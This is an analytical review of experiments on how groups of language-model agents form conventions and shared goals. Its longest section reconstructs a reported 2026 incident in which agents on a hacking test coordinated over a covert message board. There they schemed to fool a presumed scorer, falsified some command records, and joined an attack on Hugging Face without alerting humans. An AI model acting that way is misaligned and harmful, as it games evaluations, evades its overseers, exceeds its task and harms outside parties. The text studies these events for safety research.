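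The experiments covered ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. In groups of 50, after an average of ten updates per agent, agents running on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were unanimous in all 20 runs. Agents running on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo were never unanimous.

Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports B. The probability that the next agent supports A is approximately

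P(m) = ½ · [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β is the *majority force*. If β is 0, every agent in effect tosses a coin, and if β is very large, every agent joins the majority.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents support A, so m = 0.2.

| Majority force β | Chance that the next agent supports A | Where the group settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | Close to an even split |
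| 1.5 | 65% | About 93% on one side |
| 3 | 77% | More than 99% on one side |

With β = 0.5, the majority shrinks, because 60 percent of the group supports A but each agent that updates chooses A only 55 percent of the time. With β = 3, the majority grows, and each new supporter makes the next agent more likely to choose A. The threshold is β = 1, because tanh(βm) can exceed m only if β is above 1.

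A group needs a stronger force to become unanimous. Even if all N agents support A, each one switches to B with a probability of about e^(−2β) when it updates. The expected number of dissenters is N · e^(−2β), which equals one when β = ½ ln N. This value is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold by studying how the group's opinion fluctuates. Below this threshold, the time a group needs to become unanimous grows exponentially with its size.

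For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each of these models has an estimated limit on group size. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current models, although models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge tended to have higher limits. The experimenters also let a group of 150 Llama 3 agents split in two whenever it failed to agree. The resulting groups kept splitting until they were small enough to stay together.

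The university's press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, published on AlphaGalileo, reports that all ten models followed the majority. But in the 2025 version of the paper, GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the formula and sometimes went against small majorities.

The formula is the same exponential rule that Shum and colleagues used for their hunters, applied to an agent that values supporting A at m and supporting B at −m. An observer using inverse planning would therefore conclude that each agent wants to be in the majority. But a model might instead use the others' answers as evidence about which option is better, or just continue a list in which most entries are A.

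A related experiment gives some support to the idea that models treat others' answers as evidence. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes how researchers asked models to compare the lengths of lines. The models were always right alone, but began to give wrong answers when the researchers told them in a prompt that a group had done so. They conformed more to "scientists" and "judges" than to "kids" and "chatbots". This could be because models defer to supposed experts, or because they tend to agree with people of high status regardless of expertise.

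None of these explanations requires any agent to want the *group* to agree. An agent without memory also cannot have a joint goal in Bratman's sense. De Marzo told Dolan that following the majority is an ingredient of coordination, "not coordination itself".

### A majority that outlasts its cause

Models do have leanings on many real questions, and a group can get stuck on the side its members like less. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and added a bias h to the formula:

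P(m) = ½ · [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1].

Suppose β = 3 and h = 0.2. An agent supports A 77 percent of the time when it sees an even split, but less than 1 percent of the time when all the others support B. A group that starts on B will therefore stay there for a long time, even though every member leans towards A.

In groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, the final choice depended on the starting split for some questions. Given the labels "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", the agents settled on the first when they started evenly split, but almost always stayed with the second when 90 percent of them started there. Given "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", they settled on renewable energy from every starting split.

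The experimenters also added agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On the question about sex and gender, 35 such agents moved a group of 50 to the other side, and the group stayed there after they were removed. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 had no lasting effect. The paper warns that "small numbers" of adversarial agents can tip a group, but the 35 agents made up 41 percent of the enlarged group.

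A group can hold a position that its members would not choose if they started evenly split, and keep it long after its cause is gone. This is weak evidence of a group-level goal, because each agent only reacts to the current list. The same agents would support A at least as firmly if they had started with A. The group also has no procedure for responding to a new situation, unlike Pettit's group agents.

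### Conventions that nobody aimed at

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied agents that have a memory and a reward but never see the whole group. In each round of this "naming game", a program pairs two of 24 agents at random, and each picks a letter from a list of ten. Each agent gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. It can see its own and its partners' choices from its last five games, along with the results. It is prompted to maximise its own points and is not told that a wider population exists.

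Every group settled on a single letter, whether it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models. This took about 15 rounds per agent, except with Llama 2, the oldest model. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly. Each agent earned points for matching its partner, so the agents had parallel goals, and the group-wide convention was a by-product.

The groups also favoured some letters over others. When agents could use the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, because single agents strongly preferred it. When they could use only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory picked M 50.8 percent of the time, which in 10,000 trials is consistent with no preference. But groups of these agents settled on M far more often than Q.

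This bias emerged from the way agents responded to failure. After one successful game, an agent nearly always kept its letter, and after one failure it switched to its partner's letter 97 percent of the time. Neither habit favours M. After two failures, however, the agents stopped treating the letters alike:

| First game | Second game | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | M, 85% of the time |
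| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | Q, 45% of the time |

The two histories are the same except that the letters are swapped, so an agent with no preference between the letters would return to its first letter equally often in both. Across the most likely histories, agents chose M 56 percent of the time in their third game. M then produced more matches, which led more agents to use it.

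Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that testing agents in isolation may not reveal a group's bias. That is right if the test uses only each agent's first choice, made before it has any history. But they found the source of the bias by giving individual agents particular histories. The disposition was therefore present in single agents, though it does not show when their memory is empty. An observer who wants to predict a group's convention should test its members both with no history and with the kinds of history they will have.

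*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction can amplify, create or reverse individual biases, depending on how many agents take part. City St George's, the university where two of the researchers work, reported an example in which single Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more moved towards "gay". Larger groups were more predictable, although the size at which the outcome became nearly certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. Testing five agents may therefore tell a developer little about how fifty would behave.

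### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn settled conventions. They filled every agent's memory with successful games that used one letter, and added a *committed minority* of agents that always played the other. The whole group adopted the minority's letter if the minority was large enough, and otherwise settled into a mixture.

The share of committed agents needed to switch a group to the other letter ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the weaker letter, Q, switched to M with no committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, about 25 percent was enough.

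Every ordinary agent was trying to match its next partner both before and after the group changed its convention, though an observer might think the agents' goals had changed. A small minority could change the convention because each failed game made some agents try the other letter, and those agents then caused failures for others.

### What would make a convention a goal

Drivers in Britain keep to the left because other drivers do and they want to avoid a crash. They don't need to want the whole country to drive on the left. A convention becomes a goal only if the group's members care about it apart from what each gains by following it, and an experimenter can look for signs that they do.

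One sign would be that members correct those who deviate. Experimenters could test for this in the naming game by letting an agent give up 10 points to fine a partner who plays the wrong letter. An agent that wants only points would have little reason to do this, because the program pairs agents at random and never identifies them. If agents fined their partners anyway, they would be giving up points to uphold the convention. In the actual game, agents could not fine or message one another, and they usually gave way after an early failure. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 did have a message board, where they invented norms.

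Another sign would be that the convention persists after the rewards stop favoring it, but the experimenter has to choose the new rewards carefully. Suppose a group uses M, and the experimenter doubles the reward for matching on Q to 200 points. An agent that switches alone loses 50 points instead of gaining 100. Switching earns more only if more than 37.5 percent of the others switch too. The group may therefore stay on M even if no agent cares about the letter, as the idle drones stayed beside their crate. If the agents could talk and all moved to Q together, this would be evidence of a joint goal, but the goal would be a high score, not the use of a particular letter.

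To find out whether the agents value M itself, she could instead give 150 points to anyone who plays Q, whatever the partner does. An agent that wants only points would then switch to Q at once. One that kept playing M might be attached to it, or might be repeating what is in its memory. Flint Ashery and colleagues asked their models questions to check that they understood the rules, and the experimenter could do the same after changing the payoffs. She could also erase the agents' memories and see whether any that kept playing M tried to bring the others back to it.

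### Riedl's test for more than the sum of the parts

Conventions make agents behave alike, but many goals require them to do different things. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) develops tests for this kind of organisation and applies them to a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents are playing.

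Suppose the target is 200 and all ten agents guess 30. The total is 300, so they all go down to 10, and the total becomes 100. Agents that react identically can keep overshooting and undershooting indefinitely. If most of them keep their guesses while a few adjust, the group can get closer to 200. Groups of people solve the game by settling into these roles.

Riedl's tests use *mutual information*, I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. *Synergy* is information that several agents' guesses provide together but not separately. One test asks whether the group's current error V predicts its next error better than all the individual guesses X₁, X₂ and so on do when their separate contributions are added up:

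S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next), summed over all agents k.

Suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the size of the next error depends only on whether their guesses match. The current total then provides one bit of information about that error and each guess alone provides none, so S = 1. If both agents instead always make the same guess, and the total swings from too high to too low, the total again provides one bit, but so does each guess, so S = 1 − 2 = −1. This overlap, called *redundancy*, can make S negative even in a group that also has some synergy. Riedl therefore also measured the synergy between pairs of agents, and how much information the guesses of three agents provide about the group's next error.

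Short games can produce such patterns by chance, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents removes any lasting roles, and shifting each agent's guesses in time removes the alignment between agents.

He ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave only the rules. A second prompt also gave each agent a persona, with an occupation and a personality. A third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

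Synergy was above the baseline under all three prompts, but under the plain prompt the group did not steadily approach the target. Personas made the agents' behaviour more distinct, and the third prompt made it more distinct still. Three agents' guesses helped predict the group's next error only under the third prompt. The best pair among the three predicted it about as well, which suggests that each agent was adjusting to the common feedback rather than taking part in a more elaborate arrangement.

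On the first test, the evidence for synergy became highly significant only when Riedl pooled the groups. Individually, only about 3.5 percent of groups showed significant synergy, fewer than the roughly 5 percent expected by chance. The three prompts did not differ significantly in how often groups hit the target. Synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination, which makes sense in a game where agents have to respond to the same feedback in different ways.

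Three other large models gave similar results, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging back and forth. Agents running on Qwen3, one of the large models, sometimes reasoned endlessly about how to reconcile their own strategy with the group's feedback.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers need tests like Riedl's before they claim that a group is more than the sum of its parts. The tests rule out some loose claims, but they measure organisation and cannot identify its purpose. Riedl points out that synergy also arises in very simple systems, such as models of how a contagion spreads, and his plain groups showed synergy without making progress towards the target. The agents' aim of hitting the target came from the prompt, and each agent could have pursued it separately.

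### Groups with a task in common

Agents with a common task can build on one another's work without agreeing on anything. In August 2026, Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT introduced SwarmWorld, a simulated world whose agents start out identical, according to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026). The Vietnamese news site Soha describes an experiment with 200 of them on a map with minerals, algae and other resources, and with regular droughts, storms and pollution. The agents had no assigned roles, but all had the same long-term task, which was to make the environment more resilient by finding materials, building devices and writing programs for those devices.

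The researchers compared four conditions:

- *Full culture.* Agents could talk, teach, trade and edit the programs on one another's devices.
- *No communication.* Agents could not exchange messages but could inspect other agents' devices and copy their programs.
- *No explicit culture.* Agents could not copy programs or see who had made a device, and noticed only physical changes, such as a new machine.
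- *Isolated search.* A hundred agents worked in a hundred separate worlds, and the researchers picked the best result on each measure.

In one case, an agent built a device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent copied its program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it on a new device to compare the two. Some agents explored widely while others stayed near the devices to build and maintain them, and they changed roles as needed. Biologists call coordination through traces left in the environment *stigmergy*, as when ants follow scent trails.

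The researchers then removed all the agents and exposed the devices to a series of disasters. The shared world without explicit culture averaged 0.0446 for keeping its services running, about 25 percent above the isolated search's 0.0356. According to Envisioning, isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single best device. A shared world therefore seems to help most when success depends on many devices that complement one another.

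The agents could not exchange messages or tell who had built a device, so they had no way to make commitments to one another, which makes them closer to Pettit's bees than to employees. Each agent was instructed to make the environment resilient, and any working device did that, so an agent could maintain another's device without intending to help the other agent. The experimenters could separate the two motives by scoring each agent only on the devices it had built. If agents still maintained the others' devices, a parallel goal would no longer explain it.

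Agents that share a task and can talk to each other do not necessarily make progress either. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports on an informal test by researchers at Y Combinator and Olam Labs, who gave 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build a thriving civilisation in the building game Minecraft. Zombies killed many of the agents on the first night. The deaths did little to set the colony back, but it dropped many of its ambitious projects and never flourished. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

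The appointment shows that these agents could divide up work nobody had assigned, which is some evidence that they were trying to act together. But they lacked a sense of when coordination is worth the effort. By Tambe's rule for sending messages, they should have kept quiet, because at worst they would have wasted a piece of bone meal, while the discussion took 44 minutes of their combined time. This is an anecdote from a test with no comparison group, but the researchers said it resembled what they had seen in teams of coding agents.

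The researchers also had teams of GPT agents play against teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents. In one game, a bug stopped the agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents worked out the cause and shared ways around it, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. Those Claude agents could still have had a joint goal by Levesque and colleagues' account, provided they tried to tell their teammates what they had concluded. In another game, the GPT team won six of seven matches. The researchers thought it acted more like a hive, while the Claude team had a leader and made decisions more democratically. Two evenly matched teams would get a score at least that lopsided about one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence that either way of organising a team works better.

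## The OpenAI agents that called themselves a collective

Researchers gave the agents in the Minecraft colony a common task. OpenAI gave the agents of July 2026 separate tasks and meant to keep them apart, so any goal they came to share was not one OpenAI had assigned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, and OpenAI could remove non-public details from their report.

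### How isolated agents found one another

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions said an agent would fail if it got in any other way. But the test's authors estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, so many agents had an impossible task.

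Some of the agents noticed that others were using the same internal system for installing software, and that they could leave messages there. Late on 8 July, one agent asked for ideas in a post on what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 percent of those in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

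Within hours, the agents could produce flags without solving their tasks. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned", because they thought it could no longer pass. The agents' main project on the board was therefore to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. On 11 July this project turned into an attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find information about the scorer. About 700 agents took part, including over 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

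As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using a scorer of this kind, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they had. Over a thousand agents worked for days on a problem that apparently did not exist. Their agreement was weak evidence that the scorer was in use, because nearly all of them were copies of one model that had learned about the scorer from the same paper.

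The name "collective" also came partly from a mistake. In the investigators' paraphrase, the agent that founded the board reasoned excitedly that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time and were a collective. It did not fully realise that the others were messaging partly because they were following its example.

### Assignments, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task as the founder arrived with a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the board's main coordinator. It decided to delegate work and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. While it was active, its assignments made up about 10 percent of all those on the board. The share was closer to 20 percent on 9 July and 5 percent by 11 July, when other agents were directing the attack on Hugging Face. These figures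 are rough because they combine two ways of recognising an assignment.

Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to others. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. The board was therefore less centralised than a company of Tambe's helicopters, where every pilot followed one leader. Nobody had appointed the coordinator, and it could only persuade other agents, not order them.

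The agents developed rules to avoid getting in one another's way. An agent could declare itself the owner of a piece of work, post a HOLD to ask others to wait, or post a VETO to block a plan.

In one case these rules worked well. A small team kept a file in shared storage, and only its owner, agent B, was supposed to change it. The file disappeared and B did not answer. Agent D had a copy, but considered whether breaking the single-writer rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It recalled that another member, C, had once waited for a set time before acting in an emergency, and decided to do the same. D announced a countdown, received no veto, and put its copy in place. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off on making changes.

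In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it. It waited about 40 seconds, and when nobody answered, it took the silence as consent. The agent had formally followed the rule, but the others had no real chance to object.

D behaved as a STEAM pilot would when taking over from a crashed scout, but no programmer had written a rule for this. D also spent extra time following a norm when it could have replaced the file. Agents also enforced such norms. One found that somebody had overwritten shared work despite its HOLD, and described whoever did it, in the investigators' paraphrase, as reckless or malign. Agents in the naming game could not have shown this kind of attachment to a convention.

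### The reasons agents gave for joining

Agents joined the attack fastest between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July. The investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined in that hour and tag every reason each of the 100 gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
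| Infrastructure or credentials that the board could share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning favours | 21 |

Each agent received almost four tags on average. In the analysis of each agent's main motive, about 60 percent mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 percent mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues found these two motives hard to separate, because an agent might want the records to help it understand the scorer.

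The table does not settle whether the agents had parallel goals or a shared one. Nearly every agent wanted information about the scorer, which could raise its own score, while only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour and only a fifth mentioned helping others. That pattern fits parallel goals, but the information was useful to every agent on the board, so the first tag does not show whom an agent wanted it for. Since only 3 of the 100 agents did not want the information, at least 18 of the 21 that mentioned helping peers did. One of the attack's coordinators gave both kinds of reason: the records might help with its own task, and with its large budget it could "help broader ecosystem".

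The number of altruistic agents could also be higher or lower than 21, because an agent might help others without writing that it meant to, or mention the collective only because every other agent on the board did.

*Deviant Machines* (2026) compares three differing accounts of the agents' motive. Hugging Face's forensic investigation concluded that an agent had probably inferred that Hugging Face stored solutions to the test and tried to steal them. METR emphasised curiosity about the scorer. OpenAI reported that most agents already had the correct flag but believed that the grader also required the intended method, and called the result "a failed metagame". Someone who saw only the break-in could mistake it for a theft of answers, because agents could use the same searches to find answers or to learn about the grader. Investigators can use the agents' reasoning to tell these purposes apart,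 provided that their interpretation of it is reliable.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues could not read all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. To search for a type of behaviour, such as helping peers, these agents read each transcript in sections, picked out the most relevant passages, explained what was happening in each and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then studied the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a summary. The investigators checked some of the results by hand.

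The investigators did not have time to inspect and refine the table of motives carefully. They also warn that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one write-up, for example, it did not state explicitly that an agent's conduct was plainly deceptive. The investigators worry that it may have described the agents too charitably or exaggerated how well they coordinated. This matters for judging whether the agents shared goals, because if an agent describes a routine exchange of files as service to the collective, a model that accepts that description will count the exchange as evidence of a common cause.

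GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they cannot rule out that it misled them, and they point out that reading about collusion might have encouraged it to collude. Even if it was honest, it could have misread the agents, because it shares habits of expression with many of them and may mistake a figure of speech they have in common for a statement of purpose.

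OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest and marked where they were unsure of the meaning. The transcripts appear to cover a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some commands, mostly in small and obvious tests, but the investigators found no sign that agents had tried to falsify their reasoning.

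Even if we read the transcripts perfectly, we would identify only the reasons that agents wrote down. An agent that joined because everyone else was joining might still write a paragraph about the scorer to justify its choice. We should therefore give more weight to a stated reason if it also predicts what the agent did when that reason conflicted with its other interests.

The table would be easy to test. A model from another company and several people could tag the same 100 transcripts without seeing the first results. In a second test, the experimenters could replace words such as "peers" and "collective" with neutral ones. If the number of agents tagged as wanting to help others fell from 21 to 5, most of the evidence for this motive would have come from those words.

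### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the board's experiments required an agent to do something that might end its run or make it fail. Wijk and colleagues call these *self-risking experiments*. The coordinator often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and tried to persuade them to volunteer.

One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told the reluctant one that it was poisoned and had nothing to lose, and that the result would save hundreds of others. It asked the reluctant agent to "please honor commit". The reluctant agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, "Yet continuity and fairness says go". It seems to have gone ahead, though the investigators are not certain. A different agent hesitated because it had a very large budget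 left, but decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another announced a risky test and promised to report back, but its run ended. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

How much such a sacrifice reveals depends on what the agent thinks it is giving up. Suppose an agent values passing its own task at 1 and each other agent's passing at k. If it carries on as before, it passes with probability p. If it runs the experiment it is sure to fail, but each of N other agents becomes more likely to pass, by an amount d. It does better by its own lights to run the experiment if

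k · N · d > p.

If the result would give each of 300 agents an extra percentage point, N · d is 3, so k has to be above p/3.

| What the agent believes | Its chance of passing, p | Concern for others needed, k |
|---|---|---|
| It is poisoned and almost certain to fail | 0.01 | More than 0.003 |
| It has some hope | 0.30 | More than 0.10 |
| It will probably pass | 0.90 | More than 0.30 |

These numbers are illustrative, but most of the agents known to have made sacrifices belong in the first row. An agent there would volunteer even if it cared almost 300 times as much about its own result as about anyone else's, so the sacrifices are weak evidence of strong altruism. They count against pure selfishness, because an agent with k = 0 would not give up even a 1 percent chance. The two reluctant agents evidently thought they still had something to lose.

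Like the pricing agents, a selfish agent might also cooperate to earn favours or avoid retaliation, but an agent whose run is about to end can expect neither. One agent set up an experiment whose result would arrive only after the agent's own run had ended. It noted, in paraphrase, that it would never see the result but that helping would be altruistic. The investigators found very few explicit trades, such as one agent's offer to run a helper program for another that would do the same in return.

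An agent called 49903 was the first to propose experiments that would send information about the scorer to the board after an agent had finished. Several agents with little budget left tried them. Agent 49903 had more to lose, because it was already over 90 percent confident in the flag it had. It estimated that its own experiment would bring at least a 10 percent risk of failing its task, and perhaps more than 20 percent, and it removed the experiment minutes before submitting its work.

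Agent 49903 may still have cared about the group as much as the volunteers did. The same k could explain both decisions, because 49903 had a good chance of passing and the volunteers had almost none. 49903 also thought the board already had most of the evidence it needed, which makes N · d small. A fairer test would compare agents that had the same remaining budget and received the same request, but differed in whether they believed they were poisoned. If the agents that didn't believe this volunteered nearly as often as those that did, their concern for the group would have to be substantial.

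### Agents that stayed out

Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part in the attack at all. In their paraphrase, it decided that another agent's activity was malicious and should be avoided. *Deviant Machines* quotes another agent from OpenAI's report, which read about the break-in on the board and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't". Of the 533 agents already on the board, fewer than 54 stayed out of the attack, and some of those may have been busy with something else.

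Many agents that joined knew that the attack went beyond their task. One said it carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it too. It may have taken its peers' behaviour as evidence that joining was sensible, or it may have simply gone along with the majority. The same two explanations are possible in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments.

Agents on the board could also restrain one another. An agent with access to someone else's email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset, but first asked the others for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed the message because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. So at least some agents treated a single objection as binding, even when it got in the way of the board's main project. None of the agents in the transcripts tried to alert a human to the attack. The investigators found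 between three and six that briefly considered alerting humans to this or similar behaviour. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

### Parallel goals, joint goals or a group's goal

Parallel goals are enough to explain how the board began. Many agents faced impossible tasks, wanted to pass anyway and needed the same trick. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduces parts of the incident with other agents, which tried to cheat at rates near 100 percent, so the original agents hardly needed one another to acquire that aim. They also kept inventing message boards independently. According to *Deviant Machines*, heavy activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI erased an earlier board when it rebuilt the system. New agents had set up another within days. The founder of the main board did not know that yet another board had started about five hours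 before. A disposition in the model could explain these repeated inventions, but a plan passed from one board to the next could not.

Parallel goals explain the division of work less well. An agent that cared only about its own score would do best to let a thousand others research the scorer and then use what they found. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents free-riding, although agents did prefer work that would also help with their own tasks. Perhaps the agents did not think of free-riding. Many took up a line of work without much deliberation, which suggests a habit of helping more than a calculation.

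For small teams, the evidence of a joint goal is good. On Bratman's account, people who act together must adjust when one of them cannot do her part, and D did this when B disappeared. Agents also complained about duplicated work and divided up the work so that their plans fitted together. On 13 July, one agent found that its access to Hugging Face no longer worked. It reasoned that it should tell the others, and posted that this line of work could not continue. A joint persistent goal requires such a report. A language model might make one out of habit, but this agent was writing to its peers on a board that no user was supposed to read.

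The request to "honor commit" resembles the rebuke that Gilbert thinks partners in a joint commitment are entitled to make, but on its own it may only be an attempt to persuade. The reply is more informative because the agent appealed to fairness in its own reasoning, where it had no need to impress the recruiter. Wijk and colleagues do not report that 49903 had promised anyone to run its experiment, so its change of mind is not clearly a breach of a commitment.

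The agents' frequent use of "we" in their reasoning is poor evidence for Searle's we-intentions, because these models often use "we" for a single agent. The agent that weighed a benefit to the "team" against "our chance" meant its own chance, and the agent that wrote "We won't" was refusing to join the others. A search for the word would therefore suggest teamwork even in transcripts where an agent meant only itself.

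It is harder to argue that all 1,200 agents had a joint goal. Bratman's third condition is common knowledge. Any agent could read the board, but its list of messages grew so long that agents began creating separate mailboxes, so no agent could assume that all the others had read a given plan. A typical agent probably had a joint goal with a few others and a vaguer willingness to help the rest.

One reason to think the board was also a group agent with a goal of its own is that the project outlasted individual members. The founder handed its work to a successor, and files on the board preserved what earlier agents had learned. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the board had shut them down. By then, all eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Activity fell sharply, but a new coordinator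 emerged, and by the next day the remaining agents had returned to an earlier project.

Who was entitled to give instructions also became an issue among the agents. On 13 July, one admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action. Others started signing their messages to prove authorship, and by the end of the day 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. This is a step towards the authorised voice that Pettit requires, though at least one agent seems to have obeyed a signed message without checking the signature.

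The board had no procedure for deciding what it would do as a whole. When news of an opening at Hugging Face spread on 11 July, hundreds of agents changed course within hours, but each read the news and switched on its own, as traders in a bond market do. A veto could stop one plan, and a coordinator could direct agents willing to listen, but nobody could commit the whole board to anything or settle a dispute between two teams. Some of its workstreams therefore come closer to Pettit's group agents than the board as a whole does.

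There is also no clear evidence that the group had a goal that none of its members had. The coordinators and nearly every agent that joined in the peak hour wanted to understand the scorer. The volunteers sacrificed their own scores for that goal, but they had considered and accepted it, unlike the graduate student who contributes to the space race without caring who wins.

### Training agents to cooperate

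OpenAI's training may have made the agents so ready to help. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they followed requests on the board. OpenAI says it intends to keep agents isolated in most training and evaluation, but in some cases it lets models delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate. Citing interviews with Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, the newsletter Understanding AI reports that the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach objectives together. It adds that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from others disrupted their reasoning.

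Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not so surprised" by the agents' cooperation, because collaboration between agents is a trend in the industry. His company hosts spaces where people can send their agents to work with other agents through a shared message board.

Two later studies tried to isolate what triggers the cooperation. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, the experimenters added a sentence to the agents' instructions saying that the agents had been trained to collaborate effectively with others when this helped them accomplish a task together. The agents then contacted others much more often. The paper calls this possible "crude evidence" that such training could increase unwanted coordination. It is crude because telling a model about its training is different from training it, and the agents may have taken the sentence as a hint that contacting others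 was welcome.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that agents needed even less encouragement to coordinate. They began coordinating on a shared message board when one line in a configuration file listed it and no rule forbade messages. The difference from the control condition was statistically significant (p = 0.0003). This explains how a group can form quickly, but not what goals it will have. In the incident, the agents' shared goal came from the impossible tasks, and the board and their training made that goal easy to pursue together.

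A goal produced by training is still real, just as a soldier's loyalty is still real if the army cultivated it. But the goal's origin affects what an observer should predict. If training gave the agents a general tendency to do what a peer asks, they might have helped just as readily with a different project. Experimenters could test this by having a program join a similar board and assign harmless tasks that wouldn't improve anyone's score. Agents that shared the goal of understanding the scorer should ignore the requests or object to them, while agents that only tended to help peers would carry them out.

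OpenAI's response partly addresses this tendency. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes new training environments meant to teach models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels. If the training works, it should make a coordinator less effective. It would do less to prevent parallel goals, because an agent with an impossible task would still have its own reason to cheat.

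### One mind, a swarm or a tribe

Commentators have described these agents in several ways, each implying something different about their goal. The AI safety researcher David Krueger compared AI swarms to bees, CBS News reports in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* He said bees work for the benefit of the hive and might be better seen as having "one single mind". The comparison fits agents that risked their own tasks for the group. But a single mind would not need recruiters to persuade reluctant members to join an experiment, or signatures to show who had sent a message. The agents on the board also bargained, objected and sometimes refused, unlike Pettit's bees.

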